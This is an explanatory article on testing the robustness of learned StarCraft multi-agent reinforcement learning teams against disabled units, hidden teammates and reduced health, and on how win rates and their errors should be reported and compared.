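# Testing learned teams with disabled units and hidden teammates: what the win rates show

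## Learned teams, StarCraft battles and perturbations

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to act as a team. Each agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing its next action from what it has observed, and all agents receive the same reward. Researchers often judge these teams by their win rate in simulated battles, but a team with a very high win rate can still do badly when one member drops out. In *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) used QMIX, a standard learning method, to train eight marines to fight eight enemy marines on a small StarCraft II map called 8m. The team won 92.8% of its battles, but only 13.3% with one randomly chosen marine disabled.

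Both figures are means over five training runs with different random seeds, and both standard deviations are below two percentage points, so luck in training does not explain a fall of almost 80 points. The cause is less obvious. Fighting eight marines with seven is harder for any team, and this team may also have learned habits that work only when all eight of its marines do their part. Separating these explanations requires knowing what the agents learn, what they can see, and exactly what changes in the test.

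### The decision problem

The usual formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It has $n$ agents and a true state $s$, which in a battle includes the position and health of every unit on the map. No agent sees the state. At each step agent $i$ receives a local observation, adds it to its own history $\tau^i$ of past observations and actions, and chooses an action $a^i$. The $n$ choices together form the joint action $\mathbf{a}$. State and joint action determine the probabilities $P$ of the next state, and they also determine a reward $R$ that all agents share. The team looks for the policies $\pi^1,\dots,\pi^n$ that earn the most reward on average, with later rewards counting slightly less (the factor $\gamma$, typically 0.99):

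$$\max_{\pi^1,\dots,\pi^n}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\right],\qquad a^i_t\sim\pi^i(\cdot\mid\tau^i_t),\quad s_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid s_t,\mathbf{a}_t).$$

The maximum is taken over all $n$ policies jointly, so a policy can be judged only in combination with the others. The objective does not reward an agent for coping when another agent behaves in ways that never occurred in training.

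A perturbation at test time changes the problem the team faces but not its policies. Disabling a unit changes how the team's choices affect the next state. Hiding a teammate changes the observations, and cutting the units' starting health changes the first state. Lee and colleagues prove a formal version of this for their own attacks on observations and actions. They show that treating the attacker as part of the environment gives another ordinary Dec-POMDP, in which every policy has the same value as it had under attack. The same reasoning should apply to a disabled unit. If so, the perturbed battle has its own best policy, which the original training gave the team no incentive to learn.

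### Shared training, separate action

Agents train in a simulator, where the learning algorithm can use everything, including the true state and every agent's history. In battle, each agent can use only its own history. Researchers call this centralised training with decentralised execution. Under the rules in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019), agents may exchange observations and network weights during training, but during testing no agent may use the state or another agent's observations. A marine that stops working therefore has no channel for reporting it, and its teammates can find out only by watching.

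QMIX follows this pattern. Each agent has a network that uses the agent's own history to give a score $Q_i$ to every action open to it. During training, a second network, the mixing network, uses the true state to combine the scores of the chosen actions into one estimate $Q_{tot}$ of how well the whole team will do. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) restricts the mixing network to non-negative weights, so that the team's estimate never falls when one agent's score rises ($\partial Q_{tot}/\partial Q_i \ge 0$). If every agent then picks its own highest-scoring action, together they pick the joint action with the highest estimate. After training, the mixing network is no longer needed, and each agent acts on its own scores.

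QMIX cannot correctly represent situations in which an agent's best action depends on what its teammates do at the same moment. In an example from Rashid and colleagues, two agents each choose A or B. The pair earns 8 if both choose B, 2 if both choose A, and 1 if they differ.

The scores also reflect how the agents' teammates behaved during training. In the standard settings that Lee and colleagues used, the share of random exploratory actions falls to 5% within the first 50,000 steps of a 10-million-step training run. After that, an agent's teammates nearly always follow their current policies. The training data must include many teammates that die early, but it should hardly ever include a living teammate that stands idle for a whole battle. According to Lee and colleagues, the agents are brittle because partial failures of coordination expose them to patterns of interaction that they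 rarely met in training.

### The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge

Most of the tests use the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), which Samvelyan and colleagues released in 2019. It drops StarCraft II's economy and army building and keeps only the control of units in combat. A separate agent controls each allied unit. Good play involves tactics such as focus fire, in which several units shoot the same enemy until it dies, and kiting, in which a unit gets an enemy to chase it while staying out of reach.

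An agent sees only what lies within a distance of nine from its unit and can attack only within six. *SMAClite* (Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht, 2023), which presents a lightweight copy of the benchmark, describes the observation as a list of numbers. The first four show in which directions the unit can move. The entries for each enemy show whether the unit can attack it, its distance, its relative position in two coordinates and its health. Each teammate has the same entries, except that the first is a 1, which means that the teammate is alive and in range. Maps with shields or several unit types add entries for them. The list ends with the agent's own condition. On 8m the list has 80 numbers, and 35 of them describe the seven teammates.

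If a unit is dead or out of range, its whole block is all zeros. Samvelyan and colleagues point out that an agent therefore cannot tell a dead teammate from a distant one. If a test hides a teammate by writing zeros into its block, the agent cannot tell that teammate from a dead or distant one either.

The default observation includes a teammate's position and health, but not what it is doing. If a disabled marine stays on the map, an agent can't tell it from a working one in a single observation. The agent would have to notice over several steps that the marine never moves. This is possible in principle because the agents' networks carry memory from step to step, but ordinary training gives them little occasion to learn it.

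A living unit can move in one of four directions, attack a particular enemy, or stop. Dead units have a "no-op" action that does nothing. The Medivac, a healing unit, picks an ally to heal instead of an enemy to attack. In the ordinary game, an idle unit shoots back when under fire. Samvelyan and colleagues turned this reflex off for the allied side, so that agents would have to learn tactics for themselves, and left it on for the enemy. An allied marine without orders therefore never returns fire.

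The enemy army follows hand-written rules and does not learn. StarCraft II's built-in AI controls it and sends it to attack the allied units at the start of each battle. Michalski and colleagues rebuilt the opponent for their copy using one command, which makes units march towards a location and attack whatever they meet on the way. Such an opponent does not plan to exploit a gap in the allied line, though it may well profit from one. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *StarCraft+* that fixed opponents make evaluation less varied, and propose pitting learned teams against each other instead.

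A battle ends when one army has lost all its units or when time runs out. Running out of time counts as a defeat, so a damaged team cannot avoid losing by staying away from the enemy. During training, the agents receive reward for the damage they deal, plus 10 for each kill and 200 for a win. These rewards are scaled so that a battle yields at most about 20. The default reward does not include allied losses. In tests, the agents stop exploring and always take their highest-scoring action. The win rate is the share of battles in which they destroy the whole enemy army in time.

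Map names abbreviate the line-ups, with m for Marines, s for Stalkers (which shoot), z for Zealots (which fight at close quarters) and c for a Colossus. MMM stands for Medivac, Marauders and Marines. The table gives the nominal win rate (the win rate without any perturbation) that Lee and colleagues measured for QMIX on the five maps that matter most here.

| Map | Units on each side | Numbers in one observation | Actions per agent | QMIX nominal win rate |
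|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 3 Marines | 30 | 9 | 96.0% |
| 2s3z | 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | 80 | 11 | 97.6% |
| 8m | 8 Marines | 80 | 14 | 92.8% |
| 1c3s5z | 1 Colossus, 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 162 | 15 | 98.8% |
| MMM | 1 Medivac, 2 Marauders, 7 Marines | 160 | 16 | 98.6% |

Both sides have the same units on all five maps. One disabled unit is a third of the team on 3m but a tenth on MMM, so the handicap varies widely between maps. On maps with mixed unit types, it also matters which unit fails, since a team can spare one of five Zealots more easily than its only healer.

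SMAC is an old benchmark for this field. In 2019 QMIX already won at least 97% of games on several maps, but almost no games on the hardest ones, such as corridor (6 Zealots against 24 Zerglings). Three years later, *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) cited near-perfect results on most maps and introduced a successor with random line-ups and starting positions. In *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao and Xie, 2025), MAPPO, a common alternative to QMIX, won between 75% and 99.5% of games on five SMAC maps but only 40% to 57% on six maps of the successor.

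A nearly solved benchmark is useful for robustness tests because when a team wins almost every battle, a drop in its win rate is easy to see. But a high nominal win rate on an easy map is weak evidence of teamwork. Samvelyan and colleagues tested a hand-written rule that ignores the limits on sight and sends the whole team to attack the nearest enemy, then the next nearest. It won 90% of battles on 2s3z and 81% on 1c3s5z.

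### What "non-parametric perturbation" means

Lee and colleagues sort their tests into two groups. The first group, adversarial attacks, interferes with what the agents see or do during the battle. The second group, non-parametric perturbations, contains Dis-$\ell$, which disables $\ell$ randomly chosen allied units (as in Dis-1 and Dis-2), and HP-$h$, which lowers the allies' starting health by $h$ percent. Lee and colleagues never define "non-parametric", and its meaning is unclear because $\ell$ and $h$ are parameters in the everyday sense.

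To fit their usage and cover related tests, we can define a non-parametric perturbation as a test-time change to who takes part, what they can see or how they start.

The main contrast is with noise whose size the tester sets. In their random attack, Lee and colleagues add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to one agent's observation at each step, and 30% of the time they also force one agent to take a random legal action. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) attack shifts each number in an agent's observation by 0.1 in whichever direction lowers the agent's score for its action. A tester can reduce such noise as far as desired, bringing the battle closer to the normal one. Removing marines can't be scaled down this way, because the smallest change is one marine. Reduced health is a borderline case, since $h$ could take any value, but it fits the definition because it alters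 the starting conditions and leaves the agents' inputs and choices intact from then on.

"Non-parametric" here does not refer to network weights, which is what "parameters" usually means in machine learning. Non-parametric perturbations leave the weights unchanged, but so do random noise and FGSM. The term is also unrelated to non-parametric statistics, a family of methods that avoid assuming a particular form of distribution for the data.

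Hiding teammates is harder to classify. Lee and colleagues call it an attack. Their algorithm splits the team into two groups, estimates which entries in an agent's observation reveal most about the other group's actions, and sets those entries to zero. In their illustration, with one agent in the first group and seven in the second, the chosen entries are the ones that record the seven teammates, so the agent in effect stops seeing its team. "Attack" is a fair name for this procedure because it searches for the most informative entries and removes them. But a tester could also hide a teammate picked at random, which would be a non-parametric perturbation under the definition above.

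Disabling a teammate and hiding one both change the team an agent has to work with. On 8m, disabling one marine removes an eighth of the team's firepower, whereas a hidden marine keeps shooting.

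## How a unit is disabled or a teammate hidden

Disabling a unit overrides one agent's actions, hiding a teammate alters the observation function $O$, which gives agent $i$ its view $O(s,i)$ of the true state, and cutting health alters the starting state. In symbols:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{disabled unit } k:&\quad \tilde a^k_t = f_t,\qquad \tilde a^i_t = a^i_t \ \text{ for } i\neq k\\
\text{hidden teammate}:&\quad \tilde o^i_t = m^i \odot O(s_t,i)\\
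\text{reduced health}:&\quad \tilde x^j_0 = (1-h/100)\,x^j_0
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $f_t$ is the action that the fault substitutes for agent $k$'s choice. The mask $m^i$ is a list of ones and zeros that multiplies agent $i$'s observation entry by entry, and $x^j_0$ is the starting health of allied unit $j$.

The game receives $f_t$ whatever agent $k$ chooses, so the agent's choices no longer affect the next state. If the unit must do nothing, agent $k$ effectively has only one action. In SMAC that action has to be "stop", because Samvelyan and colleagues reserve "no-op" for dead units.

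Sorting perturbations by the part of the problem they change is an established idea. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tests states, actions and rewards separately. Its reward test flips the sign of the largest 10% of rewards in each episode during training, so the team learns a different policy. The definition used here excludes this test because it covers only changes made after training.

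### Disabling a unit

Researchers use different terms for this kind of failure. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Coach-Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents*, describe agents that crash. Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, describe malfunctions, as do Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) in *MaskMA*. *MaskMA* presents a transformer trained to imitate expert play on many maps. Guo and colleagues call their faulty agent a traitor. The tests in these papers also differ in almost every design choice.

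| Test | Who fails | When | What the unit does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, Dis-$\ell$ | $\ell$ units at random | Start not stated | Stands still |
| Zhao and colleagues | Each unit independently, with probability 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10 | Whole battle | Random actions |
| Mguni and colleagues | One fixed unit, or a new random one each time | At each step, with probability 0.2 to 0.6 in StarCraft | Random or harmful actions |
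| Liu and colleagues | One marine | From 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the battle onwards | Stands still |
| Guo and colleagues | Always the first unit | Whole battle | Harmful actions it has learned |

If the failing unit is drawn at random, the win rate is an average over units that may matter very differently. On MMM, Dis-1 removes the only healer in about one battle in ten and one of the seven marines in about seven in ten. Fixing the choice avoids this averaging but tests the failure of only one unit. Guo and colleagues always turn the first agent against its team. On 2s3z that agent is a Stalker, and SMAC starts every battle on a map from the same positions, so it is always the same Stalker in the same starting place. A tester can also choose the unit whose failure would do the most harm. The Wolfpack attack, which Lee and colleagues include among their adversarial attacks, interferes with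 one agent's actions and then picks follow-up targets, for example the teammates whose behaviour changed most in response. Mguni and colleagues let an algorithm learn which agent should fail, but they use it to train the team.

Zhao and colleagues draw each unit's failure separately, so the number of failures also varies by chance, whereas Dis-1 disables exactly one unit in every battle. Three of their four maps have eight allied units. At a crash rate of 0.10, 43% of battles on those maps should have no crash, 38% exactly one and 19% two or more. At a rate of 0.01, 92% should have none, so the win rate at that setting is mostly the nominal win rate.

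Zhao and colleagues draw the crashed units once, at the start of the battle, and those units stay crashed until it ends. Mguni and colleagues draw again at every step, and with probability $p$, one agent loses control for that step. In their StarCraft tests with QMIX, $p$ is 0.2. If the same agent is always at risk, it loses control about one step in five. If the draw can fall on any of eight agents, each loses control about one step in forty. A battle of 50 steps would almost always include a fault, but most faults would end before a teammate could react.

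A failure rate of 0.1 can therefore mean that a unit is lost for the whole battle in a minority of battles, or that it lapses briefly in nearly all of them. Robustness to one is weak evidence of robustness to the other, because a team can adapt to a permanent loss by reorganising but mostly needs to avoid overreacting to brief lapses.

Liu and colleagues disabled a marine partway through the battle and found that later failures did less harm. The team has time to settle into its usual play before the failure, which is closer to how equipment fails in practice. A battle's length isn't known in advance, so "one fifth of the episode" could refer to the time limit or to a typical length, and Liu and colleagues don't say which. The chosen marine may also die before it is due to fail. A tester can choose from the units still alive at that moment, or choose at the start and accept that some battles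 will contain no failure.

Lee and colleagues write in their introduction that some agents are "entirely absent" in their non-parametric tests, but in their later analysis of Dis-1 they write that the disabled unit "remains stationary". The difference affects the battle because an idle marine can still draw fire that would otherwise hit a working one. Lee and colleagues do not say whether enemies keep targeting the idle unit, but nothing in the SMAC rules would stop them. Teammates also still see it as a living ally with normal health, and a Medivac may spend time healing it.

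Removing the marine takes away this decoy, which should make the battle harder. It also makes the situation more familiar to its teammates, because the marine now looks to them like one that has died. It's not obvious whether removing the marine or leaving it in place should produce the lower win rate. *MaskMA* is also unclear about which version it tested. It says that the marine may become disabled or die, but describes the marine as stationary in the results.

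The simplest fault is to have the unit stand still. An idle marine in SMAC deals no damage, whereas one that acts at random still deals some, because 8 of its 13 legal actions on 8m are attacks when all eight enemies are in range. The random marine will spread its shots badly and wander off, and its movement may also disturb teammates that learned to position themselves around it. Zhao and colleagues use random actions in StarCraft but have crashed agents stand still in their grid-world example, so "crashed" can mean either, even within one paper.

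A test that makes an agent act harmfully needs a rule for choosing its actions. In the worst-case setting of Mguni and colleagues, the faulty agent picks an action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{-Q(a)}$, where $Q(a)$ is the learned estimate of how well things will go after $a$, so the actions with the lowest estimates are the most likely. Guo and colleagues train a traitor agent by reinforcement learning while its teammates' policies stay fixed. The traitor earns reward when allies take damage or die and loses reward when enemies do. Both designs use the team's learned values or its responses to find damaging actions, so they are adversarial attacks as well as unit failures.

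Comparing these faults requires a map where the team still wins some battles, because a worse fault cannot lower a win rate that is already zero. On 2s3z, QMIX won no battles with Guo and colleagues' traitor, but it also won none in Lee and colleagues' Dis-1 test, where the faulty unit only stood still.

One test battle with disabled units then runs as follows.

```
start the battle
F = the units that will fail        # random, fixed or selected
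until the battle ends:
    for each living agent i:
        add the new observation to i's history
        a[i] = i's highest-scoring legal action
    if the fault is active at this step:
        for each living unit k in F:
            a[k] = the fault action  # stop, random or harmful
    send all actions to the game
record a win or a defeat
```

### Hiding a teammate

The most direct way to hide a teammate is to overwrite its entries in an agent's observation with zeros. On 8m, that means five numbers per hidden teammate. The tester also has to decide whether one agent or the whole team loses sight of the teammate, and whether the hidden teammate can still see the others.

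Lee and colleagues formally define blocking sight between two groups as stopping only the smaller group from seeing the larger. In training, however, they mask both directions, so neither group sees the other, though agents still see others in their own group. The number of views lost depends heavily on how the team is split. Eight marines have 56 views of one another, counting each direction separately. Cutting off one marine removes 14, and splitting the team into two groups of four removes 32.

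Besides hiding teammates, their full attack forces actions on the smaller group at test time, with a probability of $1/K$ at each step, where $K$ is the largest size allowed for that group. This means every step on 3m and 2s3z, and on average one step in four on 8m and MMM. The win rates under this attack therefore combine the effects of hidden teammates and forced actions, so we can't use them to work out the effect of hiding alone.

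The masking isn't always complete either. On 1c3s5z, each teammate has nine entries: the five used on 8m, one for shields and three for unit type. Lee and colleagues mask eight entries per hidden teammate on this map, so on average at least one is left unmasked. If that entry is for unit type, the agent can receive a teammate with a type but no distance or health, which the game itself never produces.

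Even complete masking has a side effect, because it uses the same zeros that represent dead and distant teammates. When a healthy neighbour is masked, the agent receives the same input as if that neighbour had just died. An agent that has learned to retreat when allies die may then retreat even when its team is at full strength and winning.

An agent may remember something about where its neighbour was and how healthy it looked, but this helps only partly, because a healthy marine can also walk out of sight. The timing may be a better clue. Zeros are common late in a battle, when many units are dead. But if the units start within sight of each other, an agent in ordinary training rarely or never sees seven zeroed teammates at the first step of a battle.

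A tester can't remove this ambiguity by adding an entry that means "hidden", because the trained network takes an observation of fixed length and wasn't trained on the new entry. But the ambiguity does allow a useful comparison. If a tester hides a marine from all its teammates in one set of battles and removes it from the map in another, the teammates receive the same zeros for that marine in both. Much of the difference in win rate should come from what the marine physically contributes by shooting and drawing fire.

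Reducing the sight range from its usual nine hides everything beyond the new limit. The zeros keep their usual meaning, because the missing units really are far away or dead. But this hides enemies as well as teammates, and the tester can't choose which teammates disappear. If the sight range is below the shooting range of six, agents could attack enemies they can't see.

Liu and colleagues tested a large change of this kind, from sight of the whole map to the ordinary local view. A version of their model trained with full sight won an average of 91.3% of battles on the 11 training maps when tested with full sight, and 41.6% with only the local view. A version trained with randomly hidden units won 90.9% with full sight and 89.4% with the local view. Enemies disappear from view along with teammates, so the 50-point fall cannot be attributed to unseen teammates alone. The comparison shows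 that reducing sight can halve the win rate without weakening any unit, and that training with randomly hidden units removes nearly all of the loss.

**Masking attention.** The transformer in *MaskMA* allows another method. It takes each unit as a separate input, a list of 42 numbers, and represents a unit using a weighted average over the others. These weights are called attention, and an attention mask sets chosen weights to zero so that the masked units contribute nothing to the average. By contrast, a zeroed block in an ordinary observation is still an input, which the network interprets as "dead or far away".

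Because the transformer has several layers, six in this case, masking attention between two units may not hide one from the other. Suppose the mask stops unit A from attending to unit C, but A can attend to B and B can attend to C. Information about C reaches B in the first layer and can reach A through B in the second. To hide C from A completely, a tester has to close these indirect routes too, for example by running the network separately for each agent on only the units that agent may see.

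With an ordinary observation, the procedure is simpler. Only the agents' inputs change, and the game receives the actions they choose.

```
start the battle
H = the pairs (i, j) where agent i may not see ally j
until the battle ends:
    for each living agent i:
        o = i's observation
        for each ally j with (i, j) in H:
            set every entry for j in o to zero
        add o to i's history
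        a[i] = i's highest-scoring legal action
    send all actions to the game
record a win or a defeat
```

On maps with a Medivac, the tester also needs to check the legal actions. The game computes them from the true state, so a Medivac may still be able to heal an ally it cannot see unless the tester changes them.

### Cutting starting health

Reduced health needs only one change before the first step.

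```
start the battle
for each allied unit j:
    health[j] = (1 - h/100) * health[j]
play the rest of the battle as normal
record a win or a defeat
```

Units die after a whole number of hits, so the effect of the percentage $h$ comes in steps. A marine has 45 health and loses 6 each time another marine shoots it, so it normally dies at the eighth shot. With 10% or 15% less health it dies at the seventh, and with 20% less at the sixth. This would explain why, in Lee and colleagues' results for QMIX on 8m, the win rate is 54.3% with 10% less health and 52.5% with 15% less, but zero with 20% less. On marine maps, HP-10 and HP-15 are nearly the same test. Health is therefore less of an exception among the non-parametric perturbations than it first appears, since their effects also come in steps.

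On maps with Protoss units, which have shields as well as health, the tester must also say whether the shields are cut. Lee and colleagues mention only health.

### What to report

Samvelyan and colleagues ask researchers not to alter SMAC's observations, actions or game mechanics when they evaluate a team, so that results from different papers are comparable. A robustness test breaks this rule on purpose, which means that naming the benchmark and the map no longer specifies the test. To let others repeat it, researchers need to report:

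- **The failing units:** how many there are, how the tester chooses them, and whether the choice changes between battles or during them.
- **The timing:** when the fault starts, how long it lasts, and whether any probability applies per battle, per unit or per step. If the start is a fraction of the battle, a fraction of what.
- **The fault action:** the exact command or rule, including what happens when a randomly chosen action is illegal.
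- **The body:** whether the unit stays on the map, and whether enemies can target it and allies can heal it.
- **The hidden entries:** which agents lose sight of which allies, which numbers change and to what value, and whether any entries about a hidden ally survive.
- **The observation settings:** everything an agent normally sees. Samvelyan and colleagues list teammates' last actions among the observations, but the 80 numbers on 8m leave no room for them. An agent that did receive them could spot an idle teammate almost at once.
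- **Health and shields:** which of them the tester reduces, by how much and for which units.
- **Training exposure:** whether the team met the same fault in training, and at what rate.
- **The evaluation:** the number of training runs, the number of test battles per run, and which saved version of each policy the researchers tested. Mguni and colleagues, for instance, report the version that scored best under the fault, which tends to flatter the result.

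For Dis-1, Lee and colleagues don't report when the fault begins, whether enemies still target the idle unit, or how many battles they ran. Their released code is the natural place to check the first two. The number of battles can be tentatively inferred from two of the Dis-1 results for other training methods, which are 3.1% with a standard deviation of 5.41 points and 4.2% with one of 7.22. Three runs of 32 battles each would give these values if two runs had no wins and the third had three wins for the first result and four for the second. But Lee and colleagues say that all their results come from five runs.

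## How win rates are compared

A robustness test gives two win rates for each team: the nominal win rate $W_0$ and the win rate under the perturbation, $W_p$. Researchers can report $W_p$ alone or combine the two into a drop $D$, in percentage points, or a share retained $R$:

$$D = W_0 - W_p,\qquad R = \frac{W_p}{W_0}.$$

The example below uses the 8m results with one marine disabled. Lee and colleagues propose interaction-breaking adversarial learning (IBAL), a method that trains QMIX under their attack, which hides teammates and forces actions.

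| Training method | Nominal | One marine disabled | Drop | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 92.8% | 13.3% | 79.5 points | 14% |
| IBAL | 99.3% | 87.0% | 12.3 points | 88% |

All the measures favour IBAL here, but they can disagree when teams start from very different nominal win rates. Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams against a few enemy strategies and then tested them against those and new ones. They changed the enemy rather than disabling a unit, but the scoring works the same way. LEICA is their own method, and the other three are existing ones.

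| Training method | Familiar strategies | New strategies | Drop | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEICA | 94.9% | 89.4% | 5.5 points | 94% |
| QMIX | 63.7% | 61.5% | 2.2 points | 97% |
| M3DDPG | 7.0% | 6.7% | 0.3 points | 96% |
| SHAQ | 2.5% | 1.8% | 0.7 points | 72% |

LEICA has the highest win rate against new strategies, QMIX retains the largest share of its nominal win rate, and M3DDPG has the smallest drop. M3DDPG's drop is small because its nominal win rate is already close to zero, and a team cannot drop further than its nominal win rate. The drop and the share retained are therefore hard to interpret without the nominal and perturbed win rates. None of these measures compares a team's win rate with the attainable win rate, the highest that any policy could reach in the perturbed battle.

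The same disagreement occurs with disabled units. On 1c3s5z, Lee and colleagues tested two other defences, ROMANCE and ATLA, which train a team against learned attackers. With one unit disabled, ROMANCE's win rate falls from 99.1% to 86.5% and ATLA's from 96.9% to 85.4%. ROMANCE wins more of these battles, but ATLA has the smaller drop and retains slightly more of its original win rate. The differences are only about one point, well within the error of the test.

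Percentage gains over a baseline can also mislead. Mguni and colleagues report that their fault training improves one team on 3m by 116.7%, which is a rise in average reward per battle from 2.57 to 5.57. If they used SMAC's usual scale, on which a battle yields at most about 20, the team does poorly with or without the training.

### Counting only the battles with a fault

Some tests don't produce a fault in every battle. Mguni and colleagues therefore define a fault-conditioned win rate, which counts only battles with at least one malfunction:

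$$W_F = \frac{\text{wins in battles with a fault}}{\text{battles with a fault}},\qquad W_p = q\,W_F + (1-q)\,W_N.$$

Here $q$ is the share of battles that contain a fault, and $W_N$ is the win rate in battles without one, which should be close to the nominal win rate. The second equation shows that a high overall win rate can hide poor results in battles with faults. At the lowest crash rate that Zhao and colleagues tested, where $q$ is about 8%, a team with a nominal win rate of 95% could lose every battle that had a crash and still win 88% overall.

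$W_F$ and $W_p$ are the same in Dis-1 and nearly the same in most of Mguni and colleagues' StarCraft tests, where almost every battle includes a fault. If faults are rarer and can occur at any step, long battles are more likely to contain one, so they are overrepresented in $W_F$. A difference between $W_F$ and the nominal win rate may then partly reflect battle length. Mguni and colleagues list $W_F$ among their StarCraft measures, but their summary table gives average rewards.

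### Two sources of error

The first source of error is luck in the test battles. If a policy's true win rate is $p$ and it fights $b$ independent battles, the standard error of its measured win rate is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{b}}.$$

A win rate of 87% over 32 battles has a standard error of 5.9 percentage points, so a rough 95% interval runs from 75% to 99%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many battles.

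The formula fails for a team that never wins, because it gives an error of zero. Instead, we can calculate the highest true win rate at which losing every battle would still be plausible. For 96 defeats in 96 battles, solving $(1-p)^{96} = 0.05$ gives an upper bound of 3.1%. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses a two-sided alternative, the Wilson interval, which runs from 0 to 7.1% after no successes in 50 attempts. For 96 attempts, its upper end is 3.8%.

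The second source is training. The same method started from different seeds produces different policies, and some cope with a fault much better than others. If a researcher trains $r$ policies and tests each in $b$ battles, the variance of the average win rate is roughly

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar W) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{r} + \frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{r\,b},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true win rates among policies that the method produces, and the bar denotes an average over those policies. Extra battles reduce only the second term.

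Differences between trained policies can cause much more variation in win rates than luck in the battles. WALL, a defence trained against the Wolfpack attack, won 77.1% of battles on MMM with one unit disabled, with a standard deviation of 19.1 points between runs. Luck alone would give a standard deviation of about 7 points over 32 battles. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of about 18 points, which would come from differences between the trained policies.

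This also limits what we can conclude from 96 straight defeats. If three policies fought 32 battles each, the 3% bound applies to those three policies and is much weaker evidence about whether a fourth training run would fail too. By the same calculation as before, three failures in three training runs are compatible with a success rate of up to 63% per run.

Papers usually print a mean followed by "±" and a standard deviation. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) explains that the standard deviation describes how much runs differ, while a confidence interval describes the uncertainty in their mean. It computes the interval as the mean plus or minus $1.96\,s/\sqrt{r}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation between runs and $r$ is the number of runs. The 1.96 is too small for a handful of runs. The usual correction, from the t-distribution, replaces it with 2.78 for five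 runs and 4.30 for three. With this correction, the confidence interval for IBAL's 87.0 ± 5.17 on 8m is 87.0 ± 6.4 if the result comes from five runs and 87.0 ± 12.8 if it comes from three.

*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, measured the benefit of extra runs by training each method 20 times on eight tasks. On average, the half-width of the 95% interval was about 90% of the mean score with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five, and further runs narrowed it only slightly. On two of the tasks, the interval from three runs was narrower than the one from 20 because the first few runs happened to score similarly. A small standard deviation over three runs is therefore weak evidence that a method is reliable.

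### Working out how many runs lie behind a result

Lee and colleagues state that their win rates are means over five seeds, but the two Dis-1 results already mentioned fit three runs of 32 battles. So does another, 1.00 ± 1.80, if two runs had no wins and the third had one. One win in 32 is 3.125%, so

$$\text{mean} = \frac{3.125}{3} = 1.04,\qquad s = \frac{3.125}{\sqrt3} = 1.80.$$

Samvelyan and colleagues use 32 test battles per evaluation in SMAC and recommend five independent runs.

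A few entries prove little about the number of runs, because five runs of 32 battles with 4, 1, 0, 0 and 0 wins would also give 3.1 ± 5.41, one of the two earlier results. The full set of results is more informative. With three runs of 32 battles, every mean must be a multiple of 1/96, or about 1.04 percentage points. Of the 64 disabled-unit results above zero, 47 match such a multiple to the printed decimal, whereas about six would match by chance. Fewer than a third of the 64 match a mean that five runs of 32 could give.

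The health tests follow a different pattern, which suggests three runs of 100 battles. For the 10% health cut, all 45 means on five of the six maps end in .0, .3 or .7. Averages of three whole percentages always end this way, while averages of five can end only in an even digit. One result for the 20% cut on 8m is 1.00 ± 1.73, which matches three wins in one run and none in the other two.

The two win rates for 8m with one marine disabled don't fit three runs of 32 battles each. QMIX's 13.3 ± 1.44 would fit three runs of 40 battles, with 5, 5 and 6 wins, but IBAL's 87.0 ± 5.17 doesn't fit three runs of 32, 40 or 100 battles each. Those results may well come from five runs, as stated.

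This is an inference from rounded numbers, and it has innocent explanations. Lee and colleagues may have trained five policies but tested only three under some perturbations, or computed the deviations over three batches of battles. The win rate of each run would settle the question.

The main result on 8m holds with either three or five runs, because the 74-point gap is far larger than the error. The number of runs can matter when win rates are closer. On MMM with one unit disabled, IBAL wins 92.7 ± 2.31% of games and QMIX trained with random forced actions wins 81.2 ± 8.27%. Allowing for the unequal standard deviations, the 95% interval for the difference is about 11.5 ± 10 points with five runs each, which excludes zero, and 11.5 ± 19 points with three, which does not.

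### What an average can hide

Lee and colleagues' table of non-parametric results ends with a "Mean" column. On 8m it averages one disabled-unit test and three health tests, so health counts for three quarters of the score. The 10% and 15% health cuts are nearly the same test on a marine map. On 3m, ATLA lost every battle with a marine disabled but still has a mean of 39.0%.

The ranking of methods can also depend on how many versions of each test a researcher includes. On MMM, where the column covers two disabled-unit tests and three health tests, QMIX trained with random observation noise scores 65.4%, just ahead of QMIX trained with random actions at 65.1%. If the two kinds of test count equally, the order reverses, with 61.2% for observation noise and 61.9% for random actions, though neither gap is large enough to matter.

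Leaving out a test also changes the mean win rate. Lee and colleagues omit Dis-2 on four maps because no method can solve it there. On 8m, counting it as a 0% win rate would lower IBAL's mean from 72.3% to 57.8% and QMIX's from 30.0% to 24.0%.

The "±" in this column is the average of the standard deviations of the separate tests, which is the largest value that the standard deviation of the mean could take. In the tables for adversarial attacks, the corresponding figure is calculated as if errors in different tests were independent, which makes it much smaller. On 8m, that method would reduce IBAL's non-parametric figure from 5.17 to 2.67.

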